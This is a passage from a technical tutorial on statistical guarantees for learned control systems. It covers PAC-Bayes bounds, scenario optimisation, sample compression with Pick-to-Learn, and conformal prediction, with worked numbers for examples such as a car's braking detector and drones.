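The union bound allows unequal shares of δ. A team with 100 candidate detectors could assign half of δ to the one it expects to select and divide the other half equally among the remaining 99. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the expected choice then needs about 14,500 failure-free encounters and each of the others about 19,100, compared with 18,400 for every detector under equal shares. The team therefore needs fewer encounters if it selects the detector it expected to, and slightly more if it doesn't. The guarantee is valid either way, as long as the team sets the shares before it sees the data.

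If a model h has the share P₀(h), the term ln|H| in the sample-size formula becomes ln(1/P₀(h)). This breaks down for weights that can take any real value, since each exact setting then has a share of zero. PAC-Bayes theory solves the problem by certifying a distribution over models instead of a single one. It uses three quantities:

- The **prior** P₀ is a distribution over models that the engineers choose before seeing the data.
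- The **posterior** P is the distribution they choose afterwards. Despite the name, it need not come from Bayes' rule.
- The **KL divergence** (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(h) ln(P(h)/P₀(h)), with an integral in place of the sum for continuous parameters.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 50 control policies. A posterior that puts all its weight on one policy has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 50, or about 3.9, which equals the ln|H| term in the counting bound. Spreading the weight evenly over the best five policies lowers the divergence to ln 10, or about 2.3, and a posterior identical to the prior has a divergence of zero.

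For a neural network, engineers usually give each weight a normal distribution. If the prior and posterior have the same standard deviation σ, moving the mean of one weight by m adds m²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence. Moving the means of 20 weights by one standard deviation each adds 10, whether the network has 20 weights or a million. PAC-Bayes can therefore give useful bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples.

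### McAllester's bound

McAllester proved the original theorem in 1999. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use a slightly tighter version by Maurer. Let the cost of each trial lie between 0 and 1. The training cost is the average over the N training samples and over models drawn from the posterior. The true cost is the corresponding average over new trials. With confidence 1 − δ,

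true cost ≤ training cost + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

If a failure has a loss of 1 and a success has a loss of 0, the true loss is the probability that a model drawn at random from the posterior fails on a new trial. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so engineers can choose one after looking at the data.

With KL = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(6,325), or 8.75, so the fraction is 18.75/2,000 and its square root is 0.097. A training cost of 0.05 then gives a bound of about 0.147.

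The square root makes this form loose when failures are rare, for the same reason as in Hoeffding's inequality. It comes from a simplification of Maurer's theorem, which is more precise. The theorem limits the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the training cost q as its probability of heads and the other with the true cost p:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

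The bound is the largest p that satisfies this inequality, which a computer can find easily. Engineers call it the KL-inverse bound. With the same numbers as before, the two forms compare as follows:

| Training cost | Square-root bound | KL-inverse bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.147 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.596 |

The difference is much larger at the failure rates that matter for safety. Suppose the braking detector has no training failures and a KL divergence of 10, and the maker wants a bound of 0.001 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The KL-inverse form needs about 29,650 encounters, and the square-root form about 16.4 million.

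### Training a robot on its own guarantee

Majumdar and Goldstein applied this theory to robot control in 2018, and Majumdar and colleagues extended the work two years later. They wanted controllers that succeed in places the robot has never seen. Their trial is a whole environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles or an object to pick up. The method has five steps:

1. The engineers choose a prior over control policies.
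2. They collect N environments, drawn independently from the distribution the robot will meet.
3. They simulate the policies in these environments and record the cost of each run.
4. They choose the posterior that minimises the square-root bound itself. The KL term discourages the training from fitting the particular environments too closely.
5. They compute the final guarantee with the tighter KL-inverse form, and the robot draws its policy from the posterior.

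With a finite list of policies, the fourth step is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve reliably. With neural networks, the engineers adjust the mean and spread of each weight by gradient descent. A collision cost of 0 or 1 provides no useful gradient, so they train on a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but still compute the guarantee from actual collisions. They also have to estimate the average over infinitely many possible networks from a sample, and they account for the sampling error with a second confidence parameter and the union bound.

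The first experiment simulated a wheeled robot driving among 20 to 40 cylinders. The robot measured distances in 20 directions and turned away from nearby obstacles. The prior gave equal weight to 50 versions of this steering rule, and δ was 0.01. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true collision rates by simulating 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on collision rate | Estimated true collision rate |
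|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The bound with 100 environments is about twice the true rate, but a held-out test would have given practically the same guarantee. If the finished policy had been run in 100 fresh environments and had nine collisions, the Clopper-Pearson bound would have been 0.179. PAC-Bayes required no environments beyond those used for training.

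The team also tested a richer set of policies, in which ten steering parameters varied continuously, again with 100 environments. The robot's true collision rate fell to about 0.075, but the guarantee weakened because the bound rose to 0.224.

For a harder task, the team trained a neural network to choose how a simulated robot arm should grasp objects, using depth images of 2,000 training objects. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the robot picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL term reached about 78%, so training on the bound also seems to have improved performance. However, the held-out test gives a stronger guarantee from half as many objects, since a Clopper-Pearson bound on the 1,000 new objects guarantees a success rate of about 79% at the same confidence.

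The team also flew a 75-gram drone through real obstacles inside a netted area. Training on 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This agrees with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to confirm it, since the failure rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The guarantee itself applies to the simulator. The drone had no onboard obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system supplied the readings one would have given.

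### Stable controllers and unknown linear systems

A randomly drawn controller might make a machine unstable, so that small disturbances grow without limit. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a type of neural controller that keeps the machine stable whatever the controller's weights are. The method requires a known model of the machine's dynamics, and the machine must already be stable or have a basic stabilising controller. Each trial is one sequence of random disturbances.

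The PAC-Bayes method was tested on two simulated robots that had to pass through a narrow gap without hitting each other or an obstacle. Each controller had about 900 parameters and learned from 32 disturbance sequences. Controllers that only minimised the training cost had collision rates of about 5% on 500 new sequences. The PAC-Bayes controllers had rates between 0.65% and 0.91%.

The guarantees were much weaker than these results. Costs ranged from 0 to 1, and with the original prior the bound was above 1 for up to 128 training sequences. Using part of the data to learn a better prior brought the bound below 1 with as few as four sequences. With 32 sequences and δ = 0.1, however, two terms that don't depend on the controller add 0.19 to the bound, while the controllers' actual costs were below 0.09. The bound applies to a combined cost of distance from the target, control effort and closeness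 to obstacles, so it doesn't guarantee the low collision rate seen in the experiment. The theorem also requires a draw from the exact optimal posterior, which the team could only approximate.

Standard PAC-Bayes bounds need a cost with a known maximum, but many control engineers penalise the square of each error, which has no upper limit. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues compress such costs into a fixed range, so very bad outcomes all receive about the same cost. Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*, keep the squared cost. They consider machines from one production line, each with slightly different linear dynamics that the engineers don't know. Instead of a maximum cost, their bound requires known limits on the dynamics and on how often large disturbances occur.

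Their experiments were all simulations. In one, the method chose among 25 controllers using between 10 and 100 runs of each, and the average cost stayed below the 95%-confidence bound. In another, its controllers had almost as low a cost as the optimal controller, which used the true dynamics. In a third, with infinitely many possible controllers, training reduced the average cost from about 1,270 to between 6 and 9. With that experiment's settings, δ = 0.5 and a second parameter of 0.25, the corresponding bound would hold with only 25% confidence.

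Long runs are also a problem for this bound because it contains a worst-case growth factor raised to the power of twice the number of time steps. Over 20 steps, a factor of 2 becomes about a trillion. Luo and colleagues replace this factor with an estimate from the data during training, but the theorem requires the worst-case value.

### Which policy does the customer get?

A PAC-Bayes guarantee usually bounds the failure probability averaged over policies drawn from the posterior, while each customer's car runs one particular policy. If 1% of the draws produce a policy that always crashes and the rest never do, the average failure probability is 0.01. Redrawing the policy before every trip would give each customer that average, but the car would behave differently from day to day. If each car instead keeps a single draw permanently, the average still limits the share of bad policies. When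 the average is at most 0.01, no more than a tenth of the draws can have a failure probability of 0.1 or higher.

Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues use a version of the theorem that applies to a single drawn controller. Its confidence level covers both the random data and the random draw. If a carmaker draws a controller separately for each of 10,000 cars at δ = 0.01, on average up to 100 cars can have a controller whose bound is false. If it instead draws once and installs that controller in every car, no customer gets a worse controller than another, but there is up to a 1% chance that the bound is false for the whole fleet.

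If the team divides δ by the number of draws, it can also draw several controllers and keep the best. In the two-robot experiment, choosing among ten reduced the cost by 8% compared with an average draw. Majumdar and colleagues suggest converting the posterior into one fixed policy, for example by majority vote, or using theories better suited to fixed policies, such as compression bounds.

### Where the prior comes from

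With a poor prior, the guarantee still holds but may be too loose to be useful. Engineers need to put substantial prior weight near good policies before they see the data that would identify them. Majumdar and colleagues used simple priors, such as a preference for grasping objects near their centre, and suggested physics models or human demonstrations as better sources. Engineers can't try several priors on the training data and report the lowest bound unless they also apply a union bound over the priors.

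Learning the prior from separate data is now a common solution. Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, trained a prior for a simulated car on one set of environments and drew 40 policies from it. They then chose a posterior over those 40 using 4,000 other environments. With δ = 0.01, the bound on the average cost was 16.23%, and the cost in further simulations with disturbances was 14.44%. For a simulated drone, the figures were 19.7% and 19.0%.

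This approach loses much of the benefit of training on all the data, since the maker again has to divide its encounters into two sets. It can even give a looser bound than an ordinary test. If the posterior is the same as the learned prior, the KL divergence is zero, and with no failures in 1,000 trials at δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.0087, compared with 0.0046 for the ordinary test. PAC-Bayes is worthwhile only if the second set of data improves the policy enough to make up for the looser bound.

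Gurgen and colleagues also address disturbances that are absent from the training data. For each manoeuvre, such as a lane change, they computed a "funnel", a region that the car cannot leave under any disturbance up to a set size. They counted a manoeuvre as successful only if its entire funnel was free of obstacles. When they trained a planner without funnels, the bound on its cost was 16.66%, but the cost rose to 17.38% once they added disturbances.

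### When average cost hides failures

Gurgen and colleagues' 16.23% bound applies to the car's average cost in new environments. Each run consisted of up to ten manoeuvres, and the cost was the share that the car did not complete, so a crash during the last manoeuvre gave a cost of only 0.1. A car that crashed in every environment, sometimes during the ninth manoeuvre and sometimes during the tenth, could therefore have an average cost below 16.23%. The bound doesn't support their interpretation that the car will get through at least 83.77% of new environments.

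If every failure has a known minimum cost, the failure probability is at most the average cost divided by that minimum. Here that limit is 0.1623/0.1, or about 1.6, which is vacuous. In the obstacle and grasping experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, every failure cost 1 and every success cost 0, so their bounds apply directly to the failure probability.

The same rule can turn a bound on the average squared cost into a bound on how often a system breaches a safety limit. If a controller has a guaranteed average cost of 9 and every breach costs at least 100, a breach occurs in at most 9% of runs. An engineer can lower this percentage by raising the penalty for a breach, but only if the guaranteed average stays low. A larger penalty widens the range of possible costs, which loosens the PAC-Bayes bound on the average.

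## Scenario optimisation and compression

Complexity bounds depend on how many designs training could have produced. Engineers can often get a tighter bound from the number of samples that determine the final design.

The braking threshold from the last section shows the difference. Suppose each recorded encounter has one score, the highest that the detector gives the obstacle while there is still time to brake. To avoid unnecessary braking, the maker wants the highest threshold that misses none of the N encounters. That threshold equals the lowest of the N scores, so a single encounter determines it. The car misses a new encounter only if that encounter's score is lower than all N recorded scores. The chance that this threshold has a miss probability above ε is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as for a held-out test without failures. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the maker needs 13,809 encounters,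 even though the threshold came from the same data. This compares with 19,361 from counting the possible 8-bit thresholds and 74,200 from the VC bound.

### Replacing all disturbances with a sample

Control engineers often look for a design that stays safe under every disturbance in some range. There are usually infinitely many such disturbances, which can make the problem intractable, and a few freak gusts can force a very cautious design. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed an alternative now known as the scenario approach:

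1. The engineers describe the design by d numbers, the decision variables, and choose a cost to minimise, such as energy use.
2. They draw N disturbances independently from the distribution that the machine will meet. These are the scenarios.
3. They find the cheapest design that meets the safety requirement under all N scenarios.
4. They bound the probability that a new disturbance breaks the requirement.

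The basic theory assumes that the problem is convex. For the safety requirement, this means that if two designs are safe under a given disturbance, any weighted average of them is too. Standard software can solve convex problems reliably. One example is *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and each scenario is a whole sequence of disturbances over the planning period. Engineers also use scenario programs to fit barrier functions, one of the uses that Samari and colleagues survey.

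### Why only a few samples matter

The shortest interval containing a set of points on a line has two decision variables, its centre and its half-width. The two outermost points determine both, and deleting any other point leaves the interval unchanged. The smallest disc containing a set of points on a flat sheet has three decision variables, two for the centre and one for the radius. Usually two or three points on its edge determine the disc, however many lie inside.

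A scenario is a *support constraint* if removing it changes the solution. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, and this limits how often a new disturbance can cause a failure. Suppose the engineers draw N + 1 disturbances and leave one out at random. The left-out disturbance can cause the design based on the other N to fail only if it is a support constraint of the problem with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 are support constraints, so the chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

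That figure is an average over all possible samples. For a PAC guarantee, the engineers need to know how often an unlucky sample leads to a much worse design. In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

P(p > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

where p is the probability that a new disturbance breaks the requirement. This is the same sum as for a held-out test with at most d − 1 failures. The theorem gives the exact probability for problems that always have d support constraints, and an upper limit for all other convex problems. It also assumes that a solution exists.

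To find N, engineers set the sum equal to δ and solve numerically. They can also use a simpler count that is always sufficient, which follows from a standard bound on binomial tails:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

For d = 10, ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 2,000 × (13.8155 + 10), or about 47,600 scenarios. The exact sum requires only about 32,700. If the engineers needed only an average failure probability of 0.001, without a confidence level, 9,999 would be enough. The count for ten 8-bit parameters in the last section was 69,300.

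The 2008 theorem gives a much tighter bound than earlier results. With d = 10, ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it reduces the number of scenarios required from 112,686 to 29,513. Campi and Garatti also consider the narrowest strip around 1,650 points, which has three decision variables. Their theorem gives a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution, whereas the older formula gives a lower bound of −47.4 on that confidence and so guarantees nothing.

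### Discarding awkward samples

A single odd scenario can force the threshold too low to be useful. If a leaf covers the camera during one recorded encounter and that encounter's score is 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch it will make the car brake at almost anything. The maker may want to discard the encounter and accept missing it.

Campi and Garatti showed in 2011 how to pay for this. As Dietrich and colleagues state the result, a design that discards k scenarios satisfies the guarantee if

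C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + d − 1

For the braking threshold, d = 1 and the factor in front is 1. The requirement is then the same as for a held-out test with k misses: 16,681 encounters to discard one, and about 34,400 to discard ten. (With a single threshold, Dietrich and colleagues show, discarding is equivalent to conformal prediction.)

With more decision variables, discarding scenarios requires a larger N, because the engineers can choose which scenarios to discard after seeing the data. With d = 10 and k = 10, the factor is 92,378 and N rises from 32,700 to about 65,800. Dietrich and colleagues also give a formula that yields k directly, but it can be very conservative. For d = 10 and N = 100,000, it doesn't allow discarding even one scenario, although the exact condition allows discarding at least ten.

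### Counting support constraints afterwards

*Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti) observes that many control scientists know the scenario approach as a way to choose a sample size in advance. But a problem with many decision variables often turns out to have few support constraints. With the method in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016), engineers solve the problem first, count the support constraints, and then read off the bound for that number.

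Campi and Garatti's example is the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in a space of 100 dimensions. The problem has 101 decision variables, so with δ = 10⁻⁶ the 2008 theorem guarantees that at most 15.17% of new points will fall outside the sphere. After solving the problem, they found 28 support constraints (points on the sphere's surface), which lowered the bound to 6.71%. The true proportion outside was 3.67%. They repeated the experiment 500 times and always found between 20 and 43 support constraints.

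The 2008 theorem cannot be used with d = 28, because it requires a limit on the number of support constraints that holds for every sample, and here the engineers learn the number from one sample. Using it anyway would give 5.97%. The new bound is higher, at 6.71%, because it accounts for the number being known only after sampling. For the same reason, the new bound is slightly worse than the old one when the count comes out close to d.

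The method also assumes that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution. Rounded data can violate this assumption. If two encounters tie for the lowest score, removing either one leaves the threshold unchanged, so neither is a support constraint and the count is zero, even though the data determined the threshold.

### Sample compression

Learning theorists had studied a broader version of this idea since Littlestone and Warmuth's work. An algorithm *compresses* its data if it can rebuild its final design from k of the N samples. The other N − k samples then serve as a kind of test of that design.

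Suppose the engineers fix the k positions in the dataset before drawing any data. If a design built from those k samples has a failure probability above ε, it passes on all the others with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. But the algorithm actually chooses the k samples after seeing all the data, and there are C(N, k) ways to choose them. By the union bound, the probability that it returns a design that passes on all the other samples despite having a failure probability above ε is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. If k isn't known in advance, the engineers also have to divide δ among its possible values, giving each about δ/N.

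This argument holds for any compression algorithm, but the bound it gives is loose. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), Campi and Garatti proved a much tighter bound for algorithms with a property they call *preference*. An algorithm has this property if deleting samples it did not select never changes its selection. The smallest interval qualifies, because deleting inner samples leaves the same two outermost ones. An algorithm that selects the sample closest to the average does not, because deleting other samples can move the average and change which sample is closest.

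Gradient training of a neural network does not naturally compress the training data, because every example changes the weights. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes that no compression scheme existed for deep networks until recently, and describes one called Pick-to-Learn.

### How Pick-to-Learn works

Pick-to-Learn is a loop around an existing training method. The engineers supply a dataset D of N samples, a training method, a requirement that a design either meets or fails on each sample, and a measure of how badly it fails. Paccagnan and colleagues give the procedure in a few lines:

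1. Start with an empty training set T and an initial design.
2. Check the current design on every sample outside T. If it passes on all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the sample outside T on which it fails worst.
4. Add that sample to T.
5. Train a new design on T and return to step 2.
6. At the end, return the design and the set T.

For the braking detector, the loop might start with a detector from an earlier car model. It would train on the recorded encounter that the detector handles worst, check the remaining encounters, and repeat until there were no misses. For classification, the stopping rule can be stricter than a simple pass. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) continues the loop until the model gives the correct label of every remaining example a probability above one half.

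The training method can be anything, including gradient descent on a neural network, because the loop itself has the preference property. Rerunning the loop without some of the samples outside T produces the same design. The worst sample in each round was in T, so it is still present and still the worst, and the loop selects the same samples in the same order and stops at the same point. This requires a fixed tie-breaking rule and reproducible randomness in training.

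The argument about leaving out one of N + 1 samples also applies here. If the loop runs on all N + 1 samples and doesn't select a given one, the final design passes on that sample, and the loop would have produced the same design without it. So a design built without a sample can fail on it only if the loop selects that sample when run on all N + 1.

### The bound and a worked example

Let k be the number of samples in T at the end. With confidence 1 − δ, the final design's failure probability is at most the value of ε between k/N and 1 that solves

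C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (δ/N) × Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over m = k, k + 1, …, N − 1

If k = N, the bound is 1. The left-hand side is the union bound for ordinary compression, which engineers would set equal to δ/N alone. If the compression scheme has the preference property, they can multiply δ/N by the sum on the right, which is usually very large. Paccagnan and colleagues provide a short program that finds ε by bisection.

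For N = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| Samples in T | Bound with preference | Union bound for ordinary compression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32% | 0.61% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1.96% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 19% |
| 500 | 29% | 53% |

Suppose T has 20 samples, which gives a bound of 1.96%. If the engineers had picked those 20 at random beforehand and the resulting design had passed on the other 1,980, an ordinary test would have given a bound of 0.23%. The loop's perfect score on the other 1,980 is weaker evidence because the loop keeps training until it gets one.

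Two results from autumn 2026 suggest that there is little room for improvement. In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) constructed algorithms with the preference property for which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ. A better general bound would therefore have to use some property besides preference. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) proved that, for any k, the failure probability is at most k/N plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√N, without the extra logarithmic factor in earlier results. They also proved that no valid bound of this kind can be lower than k/N when δ is below one half. Their upper bound is compatible with Paccagnan and Tirlea's result because it uses one margin for all values of k, which is wider than necessary when k is small.

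### What it costs

The k/N term makes the method unattractive for designs that need many training samples. For the braking detector's target of ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a final training set of ten requires about 39,000 encounters in total, a set of 100 about 167,000, and a set of 1,000 about 1.2 million. Large networks trained from scratch usually need far more than 1,000 examples, so the initial design matters a great deal. As with a learned PAC-Bayes prior, the maker can use part of the data to train the initial design, but those encounters don't count towards N.

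The method searches all the data for the worst failures, but it trains the final design only on T and the data used for the initial design, which may be a small part of the dataset. Paccagnan and colleagues describe the method as using all the data for both design and certification, which is true of the search but not of the final training.

The loop also trains a new design each time it adds a sample, so reaching a final set of 1,000 samples takes 1,000 rounds of training. Early rounds are quick because T is small, and engineers can start each round from the previous network's weights. They can also add several samples at a time and get a similar guarantee.

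Engineers can also save time by stopping the loop before every sample passes. The bound then depends on the number of samples in T plus the number outside T that still fail. For example, a design trained on 20 samples that fails on three others gets the bound for k = 23. If the engineers run the loop to the end and then choose the best stopping point, they need a union bound over up to N possible designs. This loosens the guarantee only slightly, as it did when choosing among tested detectors.

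### Estimating where an oscillator can end up

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with two standard methods on the Duffing oscillator, a common test case in which a periodic force drives a nonlinear spring. Each sample was the oscillator's state at time 100 after a random starting state. The task was to find a region that would almost always contain a new final state. A smaller region is more useful because it leaves more space for a planner that has to avoid it.

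Each method received 2,000 samples and had δ = 0.01. Pick-to-Learn used 200 samples to draw an initial region and ran its loop on the other 1,800. Over 20,000 repetitions, its average bound on the probability of falling outside was 3.4%. By the formula, that corresponds to a set T of about 36 samples. To compare areas at similar guarantees, the team set conformal prediction to give the same bound or a slightly weaker one, and accepted a test-set region only if its bound was the same or stronger:

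| Method | Median area |
|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.362 |
| Held-out test set | 0.406 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.410 |

Pick-to-Learn's median region was 11% smaller than the test-set method's and 12% smaller than conformal prediction's. The comparison favoured the two competing methods by letting each try nine ways of splitting the data, from 10% to 90%, and keep the smallest region with a good enough bound, without lowering their stated confidence. A union bound over the nine attempts would have reduced that confidence from 99% to 91%. New final states also fell outside the Pick-to-Learn region less often. For conformal prediction, the average share outside was 2.3%, measured with 500,000 further simulations per repetition.

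### Controllers

To test a neural controller, the team reused the problem from Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues in which two robots pass through a narrow gap. Only the starting positions were random, and a run failed if its total cost exceeded 50. Pick-to-Learn produced a controller and a bound on its failure probability at 99% confidence, and the team repeated the experiment 100 times. The bound applies to one fixed network, so the customer doesn't have to accept a randomly drawn one, as with PAC-Bayes. It limits how often the cost exceeds 50, which is not the same as how often the robots collide.

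The direct comparison with PAC-Bayes used a much simpler system, with one state variable and a two-parameter controller. With 128 samples, Pick-to-Learn had an average bound of 0.294 and a true failure rate of 0.164, compared with 0.353 and 0.179 for PAC-Bayes. A test on held-out samples could probably have matched Pick-to-Learn's bound. Training on 64 samples should be enough for two parameters, and ten failures in the other 64 would give a Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.29.

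In another simulation, a drone had to reach a target through wind gusts without entering unsafe areas. The established method builds a set of models that very probably includes the true one, and finds a policy that works for all of them. With 50 recorded gust sequences, it guaranteed an average success rate of 38%. Paccagnan and colleagues put the same method inside the Pick-to-Learn loop and relaxed its internal safety margins, since the final guarantee no longer depended on them. The guaranteed rate rose above 64%, with the same δ of 0.008.

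The last experiment shows that requiring a convex problem can prevent the classical scenario approach from finding a controller. The team designed controllers for two systems, one of them a model of a helicopter, from 10,000 random variations of each. To make the problem convex, the classical approach has to prove stability for all variations with a single mathematical certificate, and it eventually failed as the team widened the range of variations. Pick-to-Learn continued to find controllers that performed well. It does not need a convex problem and only has to solve the design problem for the variations in T, so it could use a separate certificate for each of them.

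### When each check is expensive

Pick-to-Learn requires evaluating the current design on every sample in the dataset. That is easy with recorded disturbances and a fast simulator, but sometimes each check requires a long simulation or a real flight. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adapts the loop to such cases in order to correct a learned map of the states from which a racing drone can safely overtake another and reach a gate.

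Their version starts with thousands of unchecked states. In each round, it estimates which state the map is most likely to get wrong, simulates a flight from that state only, and updates the map. Because the estimates can be wrong, the team adjusts them using a separate calibration set of about 100 checked states. The final bound is the Pick-to-Learn bound plus an allowance for errors in the estimates.

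The allowance makes up most of the bound on the map's error probability. When two of the drones' 12 state variables could vary, the bound was about 0.10, of which the allowance was 0.08. With four variables, the bound was 0.21 and the allowance 0.20. One older method that Deglurkar and colleagues tested reached a bound of 0.003 with two variables, but it needed many more simulated flights and only limited how often the map wrongly marks a state as safe. They report that their own method gave a better balance between wrongly including and wrongly excluding states. They left out runs that needed more than 70 rounds.

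The experiment also did not fully meet the theorem's conditions, because the calibration step requires data that played no part in producing the map. Deglurkar and colleagues used one calibration set in every round, and its results influenced which states the loop selected next and when it stopped. They consider the dependence weak and cite their simulations as support. A maker who wanted the full guarantee would need fresh calibration states in each round and a union bound over the rounds, and would lose much of the reduction in flights.

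## Conformal prediction: calibrating a safety margin

A car can plan safely around an imperfect prediction if its engineers know how large the error is likely to be. Suppose a learned predictor estimates where a cyclist will be in two seconds, and its estimates are rarely off by more than 1.4 metres. A planner that keeps the car further than that from the predicted position will rarely hit the cyclist. Conformal prediction finds such a margin using only the sizes of the predictor's errors on a calibration set, so it works with any predictor.

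Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The original method retrains the model repeatedly, which takes too long for large networks. Most engineers therefore use split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and sets the margin on a separate calibration set. Its standard guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so it is weaker than a PAC guarantee. Engineers can get a PAC guarantee from the same procedure by choosing a larger margin.

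### From errors to a margin

Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives the general algorithm. For the cyclist predictor and a permitted miss rate ε, it has five steps:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run it on N calibration encounters that played no part in training. Give each encounter a score, which here is the distance between the cyclist's predicted and actual positions.
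3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Work out (N + 1)(1 − ε), round it up to a whole number r, and use the r-th smallest score as the margin q.
5. On the road, draw a circle of radius q around each predicted position, enlarge it to allow for the sizes of the bicycle and the car, and plan a path that stays outside it.

With 99 calibration encounters and ε = 0.05, r is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the margin is 1.4 metres, and four calibration encounters had larger errors. A miss is an encounter in which the error exceeds the margin. A miss doesn't necessarily cause a collision, since the cyclist may have moved away from the car's path.

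The guarantee holds for any score, but a badly chosen score can make the margin too large to be useful. If the score is plain distance, the margin is the same for a cyclist on an empty straight road as for one approaching a junction. Sun describes a common remedy: divide each error by an estimate of how hard that case is to predict, so that the margin grows with the estimated difficulty. Scaling the errors still does not guarantee a miss rate of ε at junctions.

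### Why the average miss rate is at most ε

The proof compares the N calibration scores with the score of the next encounter. It assumes that the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, leaving ties aside. It causes a miss only if it is larger than the r-th smallest calibration score, so its rank must be at least r + 1. Of the N + 1 possible ranks, N + 1 − r satisfy this, and therefore

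P(miss) = (N + 1 − r)/(N + 1) ≤ ε

The inequality holds because r is at least (N + 1)(1 − ε). In the cyclist example, the probability of a miss is 5/100. Ties can only lower this probability. Without ties, the average miss rate is less than 1/(N + 1) below ε, because the only loss comes from rounding r up.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. If engineers pick cyclists at random from one town and never pick anyone twice, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes who is left.

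When ε is small, r can be larger than N. No calibration score is then high enough, so the only valid margin is infinite. An average miss rate of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration encounters, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them.

### The guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn

The probability in this proof averages over both the calibration set and the next encounter. But a carmaker calibrates once and installs the same margin in every car. If the calibration encounters happened to be easy, the margin is too small across the whole fleet. The carmaker therefore needs a bound on p, the miss probability for the margin it installed.

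Let k = N − r be the number of calibration scores above the margin, and let t be the error that a new encounter exceeds with probability exactly ε. The miss probability p is above ε only if the margin is smaller than t, and that happens only if at most k of the N calibration scores reach t. With i.i.d. encounters, each score does so independently with probability ε, so

P(p > ε) = Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

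This is the sum for a held-out test with k failures. Vovk proved the result in 2012 under the name training-conditional conformal prediction. Equivalently, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. Its mean is (k + 1)/(N + 1), the average miss rate from the rank argument.

For the 99 cyclist encounters, the sum gives a 44% chance that the margin's true miss rate is above 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the engineers would have to use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

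The next table applies the formula to the target of 0.001, with the largest calibration error as the margin:

| Calibration encounters | Average miss probability | Chance that p exceeds 0.001 | Bound on p at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 37% | 0.0137 |
| 2,995 | 0.00033 | 5% | 0.0046 |
| 13,809 | 0.00007 | one in a million | 0.001 |

The 13,809 in the last row is also the number of encounters required in the braking detector's failure-free test. The numbers match because the margin equals the largest calibration error, so no calibration error exceeds it, just as no encounter in the test is a failure.

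More data alone does not turn the average guarantee into a PAC guarantee. A maker with 13,809 encounters who still aims for an average of 0.001 can use the 13th largest error as the margin, but p then has a 38% chance of exceeding 0.001. As N grows, this chance approaches one half, although any excess over the target shrinks.

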